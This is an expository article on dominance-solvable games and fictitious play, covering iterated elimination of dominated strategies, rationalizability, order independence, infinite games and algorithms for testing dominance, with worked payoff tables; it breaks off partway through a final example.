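# Dominance-solvable games and the convergence of fictitious play

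## What are dominance-solvable games and fictitious play?

A dominance-solvable game is a finite game in which repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies leaves each player with exactly one. Each round removes every strategy that gives its player a lower payoff than some alternative no matter what the other players do, and the process repeats on the smaller game until no more strategies can be removed. Fictitious play is a rule for learning a game by playing it repeatedly. Each player uses the frequencies of the others' past choices as a forecast and chooses a strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. The central result linking the two is that in every dominance-solvable game, players who follow fictitious play eventually choose only the strategies that survive elimination, regardless of their initial choices and how they break ties.

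### Payoff tables, beliefs and best responses

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of strategies for each of them, and a number, the payoff, for each player at every combination of choices. A strategy is one of the choices open to a player; many papers say "action" instead. A profile is one strategy for each player, and so one possible outcome. The players choose at the same time. With two players the whole game fits in a table, such as this one, where the row player picks T or B, the column player picks L, C or R, and each cell holds the row player's payoff followed by the column player's:

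| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

A higher payoff means an outcome that the player prefers, and nothing in the theory depends on comparing one player's numbers with another's.

A player may also choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and its payoff is the average of their payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. (Where the contrast matters, a strategy chosen outright is called "pure".) A player's belief about what another player will do can also be described by such a distribution. A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose the row player expects L and C with probability 1/4 each and R with probability 1/2. T has an expected payoff of 1/2 and B has one of 1, so B is the best response. More generally, if R has probability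 *r*, T yields 1 − *r* and B yields 2*r*, so T is better when *r* is below 1/3, B is better when it is above 1/3, and they tie at 1/3.

If B has probability *b*, the column player gets 3*b* from L, 2 − *b* from C and 1 − *b* from R. C is best while *b* is below 1/2, and L is best above it. R always yields 1 less than C, so it is never best.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile, possibly mixed, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the table, (T, C) is a Nash equilibrium because the row player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 by moving to B, and the column player's would fall from 2 to 0 by moving to L or to 1 by moving to R. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The definition describes players whose beliefs about each other are already correct, but it doesn't explain how they came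 to hold those beliefs. Elimination and fictitious play are two possible explanations.

### Solving the game by elimination

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives its owner a higher payoff against every combination of the others' choices. It is enough to check the others' pure strategies, as Nash observed, because the payoff against a mixed strategy is only an average of the payoffs against pure ones. (Weak dominance, which tolerates ties, behaves less well, and the dominating strategy may itself be mixed.)

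At the start, only R can be deleted from the table. C strictly dominates it because C gives the column player 2 rather than 1 if the row player chooses T, and 1 rather than 0 if the row player chooses B. No other strategy is strictly dominated yet. B is the better reply to R, and L is the better reply to B.

With R eliminated, the row player faces only L and C. T gives the row player 1 against either column and B gives 0, so we can eliminate B. The column player then gets 0 from L and 2 from C, so we can eliminate L too. This leaves (T, C), with payoffs of 1 for the row player and 2 for the column player. Neither player gets their highest payoff in the table, which is 2 at (B, R) for the row player and 3 at (B, L) for the column player. Both outcomes require the row player to choose B, which is worse than T once R is eliminated.

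Each pass of deletion is an elimination round, and the strategies left at the end form the surviving set. Here the process takes three rounds. If the surviving set is a single profile, that profile is the solution of the game. Many games have no such solution. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, no strategy dominates any other, so none can be deleted. When a solution exists, Biggar and Shames (2025) note in *Preference graphs* that it must be a pure Nash equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium, since no equilibrium can give any probability to a deleted strategy.

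### Fictitious play, step by step

Elimination is a calculation that players could do before the game begins. Fictitious play needs repetition. The same players meet in the same game in period 1, period 2 and so on, and after each period they see what the others chose. With two players, each of them does the following:

1. In period 1, choose any strategy.
2. After each period, add one to the count for the strategy that the opponent has just chosen.
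3. Divide the counts by the number of periods so far, and take the resulting frequencies as the belief about the opponent's next choice.
4. Choose a best response to that belief, settling any tie by whatever rule one likes, and return to step 2.

In symbols, let *y*(*t*) be the list of frequencies after *t* periods, and let *e* be the opponent's next choice, written as a list with 1 in the place of the chosen strategy and 0 everywhere else. Then

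*y*(*t* + 1) = [*t* · *y*(*t*) + *e*] / (*t* + 1).

Every observation has the same weight regardless of age, so a single new choice can change the observed frequencies substantially when the record is short but barely changes them when it is long.

Suppose the row player follows the rule but the opponent does not, and the opponent has chosen R in two of the first six periods. The frequency of R is then 1/3, so T and B tie. If the opponent chooses R in period 7, the frequency rises to 3/7 and the row player picks B in period 8. If the opponent chooses anything else, the frequency drops to 2/7 and the row player picks T.

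Definitions of fictitious play vary slightly. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, replace the arbitrary first choice with initial weights, which work like imaginary observations made before the first period. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lets the tie-breaking rule depend on the period, on chance or on stored information, as long as it always selects a best response. Moon shows that if two of a player's strategies always give the same payoff, a tie-breaking rule with one bit of memory can keep their frequencies swinging back and forth forever. In a dominance-solvable game, the tie-breaking rule may affect the early periods, but it cannot change where the players end up.

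### Frequencies and choices

Fictitious play can converge in two senses. The choices converge if, from some period on, the players repeat a single profile. The frequencies converge if each action's share of a player's past choices approaches a fixed number, which can happen even if the choices keep changing forever.

Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate the difference with a game of two rows and three columns. From their chosen initial weights, the players reach a pure equilibrium in period 8. They stay there because the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by deviating alone, and each repetition strengthens the beliefs that led them to it. Fudenberg and Kreps then lower only the column player's payoff at that equilibrium, from 4.7 to 4. The profile is still a strict equilibrium, but from the same weights the players never reach it. Their choices follow ever longer cycles,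 while the frequencies of those choices approach a mixed Nash equilibrium, with 1/3 on the first row and 2/5 and 3/5 on two of the columns.

*Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls convergence of the frequencies "weak convergence" and convergence of the period-by-period strategies "strong convergence". Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that weak convergence amounts to learning a mixed strategy. The players' beliefs settle down but their behaviour does not, and their choices can be correlated over time even though they decide independently.

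These problems do not arise in a dominance-solvable game, because the players' choices eventually settle and so the frequencies converge. If the column player chooses C in every period after the fiftieth, then L and R together make up at most 50/*t* of the record after *t* periods, and that share shrinks towards zero. The game also has only one equilibrium, so the players can approach no other. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies always approach the set of equilibria, but Moon proves that in some games with many equilibria they may never converge to any single one.

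### Where the two ideas came from

Fictitious play began as a method of computation. Brown (1949), in the RAND Corporation report *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, presented systems of differential equations whose steady states solve a game, along with related difference equations for digital computers. The name appears in the title of Brown's 1951 paper, "Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play", published in a volume on the mathematics of economic planning that grew out of a RAND-supported conference in Chicago in June 1949 (*Book Reviews*). Fudenberg and Kreps point out that the procedure was at first a way to compute equilibria, or perhaps a description of a player's reasoning before the game. It was later used as a model of how people behave in repeated play.

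Brown conjectured that in zero-sum games fictitious play converges to the value of the game, the average payoff that each side can secure against the other. Robinson (1951) proved this in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*.

The four steps above describe the modern rule, in which both players update simultaneously. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found from the early papers that Brown's players originally updated in turn, so that one of them responded to a record that already included the other's latest choice. Brown mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant. Robinson's proof covers both versions, and she remarked that the alternating one seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Later authors nonetheless adopted the simultaneous version, which treats the players symmetrically, and the alternating one was gradually forgotten.

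Iterated elimination has an equally early source. The *Annals of Mathematics* printed Nash's 1951 paper directly before Robinson's, and Nash's paper contains the essential step: removing some of one player's strategies may make it possible to remove strategies of another. Nash put the idea to work on a simplified poker game for three players, using dominance and proofs by contradiction to discard most of the possible betting behaviour before solving equations for the rest. (Nash also called certain games "solvable", but meant something else by it, namely that players can mix and match strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium.)

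Moulin (1979), in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*, used the term for voting procedures that can be resolved by successively eliminating dominated strategies. He proposed dominance solvability as a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, under which no voter can ever gain by misreporting a preference. He showed that several familiar procedures meet this weaker requirement, including voting by veto and voting through a series of binary choices. Biggar and Shames cite Moulin (1984) for the general class of dominance-solvable games.

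### Why the agreement between them is of interest

The two procedures require very different things of the players. Elimination models how players reason about each other's rationality, and each further round requires a further layer of this reasoning. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, restate the classic form of this correspondence, in which a strategy survives *m* rounds exactly when it is consistent with rationality and with belief in rationality up to order *m* − 1. In the example, eliminating R requires only that the column player is rational, in the sense of choosing a best response to some belief. Eliminating B also requires the row player to believe that the column player is rational. Eliminating L also requires the column player to believe that the row player is rational and holds that belief. A game that takes ten rounds to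 solve requires a chain of beliefs about beliefs that few people could state, let alone rely on.

Fictitious play needs no such chain of reasoning. Each player uses only their own payoffs and the record of the opponent's past actions, so the row player never has to look at the second number in any cell or assume anything about how the opponent reasons. The prediction of (T, C) therefore does not depend on common knowledge, and players who could not follow the reasoning can still reach (T, C) by counting the opponent's actions. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) report in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* that this simplicity has made the rule one of the more convincing explanations of equilibrium play. They are sceptical, because they also prove that it can converge extremely slowly, even in games that can be solved by elimination.

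The rule has assumptions of its own, though, and they are odd ones. Fudenberg and Kreps show that counting in this way is what a Bayesian would do, given a suitable prior, if certain that the opponent draws from the same unknown mixed strategy in every period. Two players who both follow the rule are both wrong about this, because each is facing someone who learns. They also look only one period ahead, and a more patient player can exploit that. Fudenberg and Kreps give this example:

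| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down dominates Up, after which Left beats Right, and the solution gives the row player 2. If the row player instead chooses Up in every period, an opponent who follows fictitious play switches to Right once Up makes up more than a third of the record of play. The row player then earns 3 per period from a dominated strategy. Convergence to the solution therefore presupposes that no player tries to influence another's beliefs. Fudenberg and Kreps find this assumption most plausible in large populations, where people rarely meet the same opponent twice and so have little to gain from influencing an opponent's future play.

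## Which strategies may be removed, and does the order matter?

So far, every deletion has compared one pure strategy with another. That test overlooks some strategies that a player should still never choose, because two strategies together can outdo a third that neither outdoes alone. In this game the row player has three strategies and the column player two:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
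| **M** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

M gives the row player 1 against either column. Neither T nor B alone dominates M, because T gives 0 against R and B gives 0 against L. But playing T and B with probability 1/2 each gives an expected payoff of 3/2 against either column, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates M. So does any mixture of T and B in which the probability of T is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3. After M is removed, L gives the column player 1 against both remaining rows and R gives 0, so R can be removed too. Against L, T gives the row player 3 and B gives 0, so B is removed and (T, L) is the solution.

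If only pure strategies could dominate, no strategy could be eliminated. M would stay, R would stay because it is the better reply to M, and B would stay because it is the best reply to R. The game is therefore dominance-solvable but not purely dominance-solvable. In larger games, a dominating mixture is hard to spot by eye, but a linear program will find one if it exists.

### Dominance and beliefs

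The row player doesn't need to toss the coin to do better than M. If the row player believes that L has probability *q*, T has an expected payoff of 3*q* and B has one of 3(1 − *q*). The larger of these is always at least 3/2, while M gives only 1. So for every belief some pure strategy beats M, but which one depends on *q*.

The general result is Pearce's lemma, from *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984). In a finite two-player game, a strategy is strictly dominated by a pure or mixed strategy exactly when it is not a best response to any belief about the opponent.

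One half of the proof repeats the argument about M. If a mixture dominates a strategy *s*, the mixture has a higher expected payoff than *s* under any belief. That payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in the mixture, so under each belief at least one of them also does better than *s*.

The other half is less obvious because it requires a single mixture that beats *s* against every column. Suppose that *s* is not a best response to any belief. Consider a new zero-sum game in which the row player's payoff from each strategy is its advantage over *s* in the original game. This game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, in which the row player uses some mixture *m* and the column player some mixture *y*. Since *s* is not a best response to the belief *y*, some strategy has a positive advantage over *s* against *y*, so the row player's equilibrium payoff must be positive.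 The column player cannot lower that payoff by switching to any other column. So *m* has a positive advantage over *s* against every column, which means that *m* strictly dominates *s*. In the example, with M as *s*, the advantages are 2 and −1 for T and −1 and 2 for B. Both players mix evenly in equilibrium, and the row player's payoff is 1/2, which is the margin by which the coin toss beats M.

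M is strictly dominated only if it pays less than 3/2. If it paid exactly 3/2, it would tie for best response at *q* = 1/2, and the coin toss would match its payoff but not exceed it. If it paid 2 instead of 1, it would be the best response whenever *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and no mixture would dominate it.

The lemma depends on letting beliefs be probabilities. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, gives an example in which they are not:

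| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

C is not a best response to X or to Y. If we delete it, X beats Y, then A beats B, and the game appears to be solved at (A, X). But C ties with A and B for a row player who thinks X and Y equally likely, and nothing strictly dominates it. The game also has an equilibrium in which the row player chooses C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, while the column player mixes evenly. Deleting every strategy that is not a best response to one of the opponent's pure strategies therefore removes more than strict elimination does, and it can eliminate mixed equilibria.

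### Rationalizability

Pearce's lemma concerns one round of elimination. Applied repeatedly, it connects elimination to rationalizability, a theory of what rational players could do that Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce developed independently. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief about the opponent, and every strategy to which that belief gives positive probability is itself a best response to some belief the opponent could hold, and so on without end.

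Bernheim wanted to separate rationality from equilibrium. He gives a game with four strategies for each player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both choose their second strategy. Player A can still justify the first strategy by expecting B to choose the third. B would choose the third if B expected A's third, A would choose that if A expected B's first, and B would choose that if B expected A's first. The chain then repeats, so every strategy in it is rationalizable. Bernheim adds that if both players played only their first and third strategies, and each were equally likely to outguess the other, they would average 3.5 each, compared with 3 in equilibrium. Only the fourth strategies are not rationalizable, and iterated elimination also removes them.

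With two players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive strict elimination. With three or more, the answer depends on what a belief may look like. Suppose that players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails, and player 3 has these payoffs:

| Player 3's strategy | Both heads | One of each | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Heads** | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 0 | 12 |
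| **Safe** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If player 3 is certain that the others will agree, and thinks heads and tails are equally likely, then Match, Heads and Tails each pay 6 and Safe pays 4. Match is a best response to this belief, so nothing strictly dominates it. But suppose that player 3 must treat the two choices as independent, with probabilities *p* and *q* of heads. Match does at least as well as Heads only if two tails are at least as likely as two heads, and at least as well as Tails only if two heads are at least as likely as two tails. For Match to be a best response, these outcomes must therefore be equally likely, which means *p* + *q* = 1. Each then has probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4, so Match pays at most 3. Safe pays more, so Match is not a best response to any independent belief.

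Bernheim required a player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent, arguing that players who choose separately cannot affect each other. His set of rationalizable strategies can therefore be smaller than the surviving set. His argument seems insufficient, because two people who choose separately may both follow a custom that a third person knows to exist but cannot identify, and the third person's forecasts of their choices will then be correlated. As Chen and Micali (2012) note in *The Order Independence of Iterated Dominance in Extensive Games*, rationalizability and survival coincide for any number of players if beliefs may be correlated.

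In a dominance-solvable game the disagreement has no consequences. Bernheim's set lies inside the surviving set and is never empty in a finite game, so if only one profile survives, that profile is also the only rationalizable one. This is a stronger recommendation than being an equilibrium. Bernheim held that a player has very compelling reasons to choose an equilibrium strategy when no other strategy is rationalizable, whereas in general he thought equilibrium needed some further psychological story. (He did not think that repetition could supply one, since players who know that they will meet again are playing a different, larger game.)

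### Why the solution is the only equilibrium

Apt leaves the proof of the link between elimination and equilibrium as an exercise. It is short, and the same idea works for several later claims.

Elimination never removes a strategy that has positive probability in a Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. Suppose it did for some equilibrium, and let *s* be such a strategy, belonging to player *i*, removed in the first round in which this happens. At the start of that round, all the strategies that the other players use in the equilibrium are still present. Some mixture of player *i*'s strategies does strictly better than *s* against every combination of the others' remaining strategies, so it also does better against their equilibrium behaviour. At least one pure strategy in the mixture must then do better than *s* too. This contradicts the fact that every strategy a player uses with positive probability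 in an equilibrium is a best response, since the player would otherwise gain by dropping it.

Elimination also doesn't create equilibria. Suppose the game that remains at the end has an equilibrium, and let *b* be player *i*'s best response to it among all the strategies of the original game. No round can have removed *b*, because the opponents' equilibrium strategies were present in every round, and any mixture that dominated *b* would have contained a strategy that does better than *b* against them. So *b* is still available at the end, and player *i*'s equilibrium strategy does at least as well as *b*. The profile is therefore an equilibrium of the original game too. This argument requires a best response to exist, which is guaranteed when the number of strategies is finite.

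If only one profile is left, it is an equilibrium of the reduced game, and hence of the original game. No other equilibrium can exist, since it would have to use a deleted strategy.

The solution is also the only correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile at random from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player gains by disobeying. Suppose that the mediator sometimes recommends strategies that elimination removes, and let *s* be one of those removed earliest. A player told to play *s* can infer something about the other players' recommendations, but the resulting belief gives probability only to strategies that were still present when *s* was removed. Under that belief, the mixture that dominated *s* still gives a higher expected payoff than *s*, so the player would disobey. The mediator can therefore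 recommend only the solution, whereas in other games a mediator can help players coordinate on outcomes that they could not reach alone.

A game can have a single equilibrium without being dominance-solvable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, but elimination removes no strategies.

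### Strict elimination in any order

Several strategies are often strictly dominated at once, and they can be deleted all together, one at a time, or one player's first. In a finite game, the same strategies survive whatever the order. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) proved this for dominance by pure strategies in *On the order of eliminating dominated strategies*, and Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook proved it for dominance by mixed strategies. Bernheim had written in a footnote that order does affect the result with more than two players, but this is wrong for strict dominance in a finite game.

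Apt (2010), in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence*, reduces order independence to one property, which he calls being hereditary: a dominated strategy must remain dominated after other dominated strategies are deleted. Deleting the opponents' strategies preserves domination, because a mixture that does better against every combination of their choices also does better against any smaller collection. However, the deletions could remove the dominator. If the row player in the first game of this section had a fourth strategy, N, that always paid 1/2, M would dominate N. Deleting M first would remove that dominator, but the coin toss between T and B that dominated M would also dominate N.

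We can always replace a deleted strategy in a dominating mixture with the mixture that dominated it. If the replacement contains the deleted strategy, we drop that strategy and scale up the remaining probabilities, which only improves the payoff. After finitely many replacements, the dominating mixture contains only strategies that are still present.

Suppose two people start from the same game and delete different sets of its dominated strategies. In the next round, each can delete any of those dominated strategies they left the first time, so both can reach the same game. A lemma that Newman published in 1942 then implies that every order of deletion leads to the same final game. If some game had two possible end points, at least one of its next steps would lead to another game with two possible end points, and so on without end, which is impossible when there are only finitely many strategies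 to delete.

Order can still change how many rounds elimination takes. Deleting one strategy at a time takes more rounds than deleting every dominated strategy in each round, so counting rounds makes sense only for the faster procedure.

### Weak dominance

A strategy weakly dominates another if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. This looks like a small relaxation, but it undoes the result about order:

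| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, R weakly dominates L, because both give the column player 1 against M but only R gives 1 against B. Deleting L leaves M and B against R, and in either case the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R, because only L gives the column player 1 against T. Deleting R leaves T and M against L, and both players get 1. If we delete T and B together, the column player is indifferent between L and R, and elimination stops with both outcomes still possible. The row player's payoff is therefore 2, 1 or undetermined, depending only on the order of deletion.

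Weak dominance lacks the hereditary property. After T and L are deleted, M no longer weakly dominates B, because M did better than B only against L. Under strict dominance, the advantage holds against every remaining column, so deleting some of them cannot remove it.

Weak elimination can also lose equilibria. Apt adds a third strategy, Edge, to matching pennies and gives both players −1 if either chooses it. Both players choosing Edge is an equilibrium, because neither can avoid the −1 by switching alone, and it is the only pure one. But Edge is weakly dominated for both players, and deleting it leaves ordinary matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

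Deleting every weakly dominated strategy at once can also leave a game unsolved when deleting fewer would solve it. In another of Apt's games, the row player chooses T or B and the column player chooses L, M or R. The column player gets 1 at (T, L), the row player gets 1 at (T, M) and at (B, R), and all other payoffs are 0. L therefore weakly dominates M and R. Deleting both leaves the row player indifferent between T and B, so the game is unsolved. Deleting only R lets T weakly dominate B, and the process then reaches (T, L).

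Any equilibrium of the game left by weak elimination is also an equilibrium of the original finite game, though the original may have others. Order matters in the 3×2 game above because, when the row player chooses M, the column player is indifferent between L and R but the row player is not. As Chen and Micali report, Marx and Swinkels showed in 1997 that a condition on ties makes the final payoffs independent of order. In its simplest form, the condition is that whenever a player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, given the others' choices, everyone else is indifferent too. Zero-sum games satisfy it. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (Apt and Simon, 2023) recalls a related result for finite zero-sum games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. If such a game has *n* possible outcomes, deleting every weakly dominated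 strategy in each round reduces it to a single outcome within *n* − 1 rounds.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies also needs a different justification from deleting strictly dominated ones. Bernheim discusses a game suggested by Mark Machina in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice, yet every number is rationalizable. A player certain that the opponent will name 8 loses nothing by naming 7. Bernheim considers such a choice not irrational, but finds the certainty behind it implausible. Strict elimination requires no assumption about how certain players can be. The same difficulty arises in fictitious play, since players who start at (T, L) in the 3×2 game above can stay there forever if the row player breaks ties in favour of T.

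### Games with infinitely many strategies

The proofs above rely on finiteness, which many economic models lack because a price or a quantity can be any number in a range. *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance* (Dufwenberg and Stegeman, 2002) shows that without finiteness, the result of elimination can depend on the order even under strict dominance. Elimination can also remove every strategy, or fail to finish in any countable number of steps. It can also leave spurious equilibria, which are equilibria of the reduced game but not of the original one.

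A very simple game produces most of these failures. Each player names a natural number and receives that number as a payoff, so every number is strictly dominated by the next. Apt compares three ways of deleting strategies. Deleting every dominated strategy at once leaves nothing. Deleting everything except 0 leaves both players naming 0, which looks like a solution even though either would rather name 1. Deleting one number at a time never ends. In a finite game, a chain of ever better strategies has a last member, which survives and justifies deleting the others.

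Dufwenberg and Stegeman also found conditions that rule out these failures. If best responses always exist, no spurious equilibria appear. Order does not matter if the strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, bounded and including their end points) and no player's payoff suddenly drops as their own strategy reaches a limit. If payoffs are also continuous in everyone's strategies, elimination leaves a unique, non-empty set of strategies. *On the maximal reduction of games* (Patriche, 2013) extended the results on order to a class of games with discontinuous payoffs and also covered dominance by mixed strategies.

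Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, changed the procedure instead of restricting the games. They consider only dominance by pure strategies. In their procedure, a deleted strategy can still dominate others, and players can continue deleting from the strategies that remain after infinitely many rounds.

Both amendments have a natural reading. Reasoning that an opponent will not choose something narrows a player's beliefs about the opponent, but it does not remove any of the player's own options. The player can still choose a number they had ruled out if it turns out to be better than those that remain. Chen and colleagues show why extra rounds are needed with an example from Dufwenberg and Stegeman. Two firms choose quantities, and elimination narrows each firm's choice ever closer to 1/3. A third player has two strategies, one of which is better if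 both quantities are exactly 1/3, while the other is better in all other cases. Neither of these strategies can be eliminated in any finite round, so the process needs one more round after infinitely many.

With these changes the result never depends on the order, whatever the strategy sets and payoffs. The proof is easier than in the finite case, because a dominator can no longer disappear. In the game of naming numbers, a player left with only 0 deletes it because 1 dominates it, and the procedure correctly ends with no strategies, since the game has no equilibrium. However, the surviving profiles may still not be equilibria of the original game. Chen and colleagues construct a game in which elimination leaves both players with the numbers from 1/2 to 1, all giving a payoff of 1, so every remaining profile is an equilibrium of the reduced game. In the original game, a player whose opponent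 chooses 0.7 would get 1.4 by switching to 0.4, which has been deleted. This cannot happen if only one profile survives, so in dominance-solvable games the amended procedure always ends at the unique pure equilibrium.

The ordinary procedure is simpler, and *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) shows exactly when it is safe to use, again for dominance by pure strategies. The two procedures lead to the same result if and only if, at every nonempty outcome of the ordinary one, every strategy still dominated by any strategy in the original game has a dominator that is itself undominated. Finite games always meet this condition.

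Elimination can still give a poor result when order makes no difference, as a counterexample by Crescenzi shows. One player chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, the other from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and both may also choose 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both get 0 if both choose 1. At every stage exactly one strategy is dominated, first 0, then 1/2, then 2/3, so there is only one possible order. After infinitely many rounds, both players are left choosing 1 and receiving 0, though either could do better by switching to any deleted number except 0.

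## How can dominance solvability be tested from payoffs, and how common is it?

In a finite game, the order of strict elimination does not affect the result, so a program can test for dominance solvability by deleting any strictly dominated strategy it finds until no such strategies remain. It never has to backtrack, so its running time depends mainly on how hard it is to recognise a dominated strategy.

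### Comparing pure strategies

Suppose first that only pure strategies may dominate. A game with *m* rows and *n* columns has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of rows, and each pair takes *n* comparisons, one per column. The columns work the same way, so a full pass takes *mn*(*m* + *n* − 2)/2 comparisons, or 900 in a 10×10 game. A game of that size allows at most 18 deletions, so restarting after each one could take up to 16,200 comparisons.

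Most of that work repeats earlier comparisons. Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games*, avoid the repetition by storing, for each ordered pair of a player's strategies, the number of opposing strategies that prevent the first from dominating the second. In the game from the first section whose solution is (T, C), only column R prevents T from dominating B, and only row B prevents C from dominating L, so both counts are 1. The count for C over R is 0, so R can be deleted. Deleting R lowers the count for T over B to 0, so B can be deleted next. Deleting B lowers the count for C over L to 0, so L can then be deleted.

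In a 10×10 game, the initial counts take 900 comparisons and all later updates together take at most 810. For an *m* × *n* game, the work grows with the cube of *m* + *n*, compared with the fourth power for the naive method.

Knuth and colleagues used a looser rule than strict dominance, under which a strategy can be eliminated whenever another is at least as good against every opposing strategy. They believed that the order of elimination would not affect the final game, except for relabelling. Pauly (2016), in *The Computational Complexity of Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies*, gives a counterexample with one row and two columns. The column player gets 0 from both columns, while the row player gets 0 from one and 1 from the other. Either column can be eliminated, and the two possible remaining games differ. The counting method also works for strict dominance, where this problem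 cannot arise.

Extra processors probably cannot speed up the procedure dramatically, because each deletion may depend on the previous one. Pauly shows that deciding whether strict elimination by pure strategies removes a given strategy is P-complete once payoffs take three or more values. P-complete problems are the problems solvable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) that researchers consider least likely to benefit from parallel computing.

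Testing for dominance by pure strategies only requires knowing which of two payoffs is larger, so a preference graph contains enough information. Dominance by mixed strategies also depends on the sizes of the payoff differences.

### Finding a dominating mixture

There are infinitely many mixtures, so a program cannot check them one by one. It can instead solve a linear program, which is the problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, sets it up with a margin *y*. To test a strategy *s*, choose a probability *p*(*k*) for each of the player's other strategies *k*, together with *y*, so as to

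maximise *y*

subject to Σ *p*(*k*) · *u*(*k*, *c*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *c*) + *y* for every opposing profile *c*,

with Σ *p*(*k*) = 1 and every *p*(*k*) ≥ 0.

Here *u*(*k*, *c*) is the player's payoff from *k* when the others choose *c*. The left side of each inequality is the mixture's expected payoff, so *y* is the smallest margin by which the mixture beats *s*. Some mixture strictly dominates *s* exactly when the maximum *y* is positive. The margin *y* is needed because linear programs allow "at least" constraints but not "more than" constraints.

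This table, adapted from Etessami, gives only the row player's payoffs, and D is the row to test:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **D** | 5 | 5 | 8 |

If the mixture gives A, B and C the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the constraints are 30*a* ≥ 5 + *y*, 30*b* ≥ 5 + *y* and 30*c* ≥ 8 + *y*. Adding them gives 30 ≥ 18 + 3*y*, so *y* cannot exceed 4. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 reach that limit, with expected payoffs of 9, 9 and 12 against D's 5, 5 and 8. D is therefore strictly dominated. Because the margin is 4, the same mixture would still dominate D if every payoff in the table were wrong by less than 2.

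Adding the three constraints amounts to treating the columns as equally likely. Under that belief, A, B and C each yield 10 and D yields 6, so no mixture can beat D by more than 4 in every column. If D instead yielded 12 in every column, it would be the best response to the same belief, and the largest possible *y* would be −2. Solving any linear program of this kind also gives such a belief. A solver can therefore produce either a mixture that dominates the strategy or a belief to which the strategy is a best response, which are the two possibilities in Pearce's lemma.

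With more than two players, the program needs one inequality for every combination of the opponents' strategies. For ten players with two strategies each, that means 512 inequalities per test. But the payoff table also lists payoffs for every combination, so the test still runs in time polynomial in the table's size.

Repeating the test, as iterated strict dominance requires, still takes polynomial time, whether or not mixtures may dominate, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) point out in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*. A 10×10 game starts with 20 strategies, so even if each pass deleted only one, the whole procedure would solve at most 20 + 19 + … + 3 = 207 linear programs.

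### Short proofs of dominance

A deletion is easier to check by hand when the dominating mixture uses only a few strategies. *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024) proves that in a two-player game, a strictly dominated strategy always has a dominating mixture that uses no more pure strategies than the opponent has. This bound is tight, and the table above reaches it, because any mixture of only two rows from A, B and C gives a payoff of 0 in some column.

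Insisting on short proofs makes elimination harder. Conitzer and Sandholm show that order starts to matter if a dominating mixture may contain at most two pure strategies. A slightly altered version of their example has five rows, with these payoffs for the row player:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **5** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

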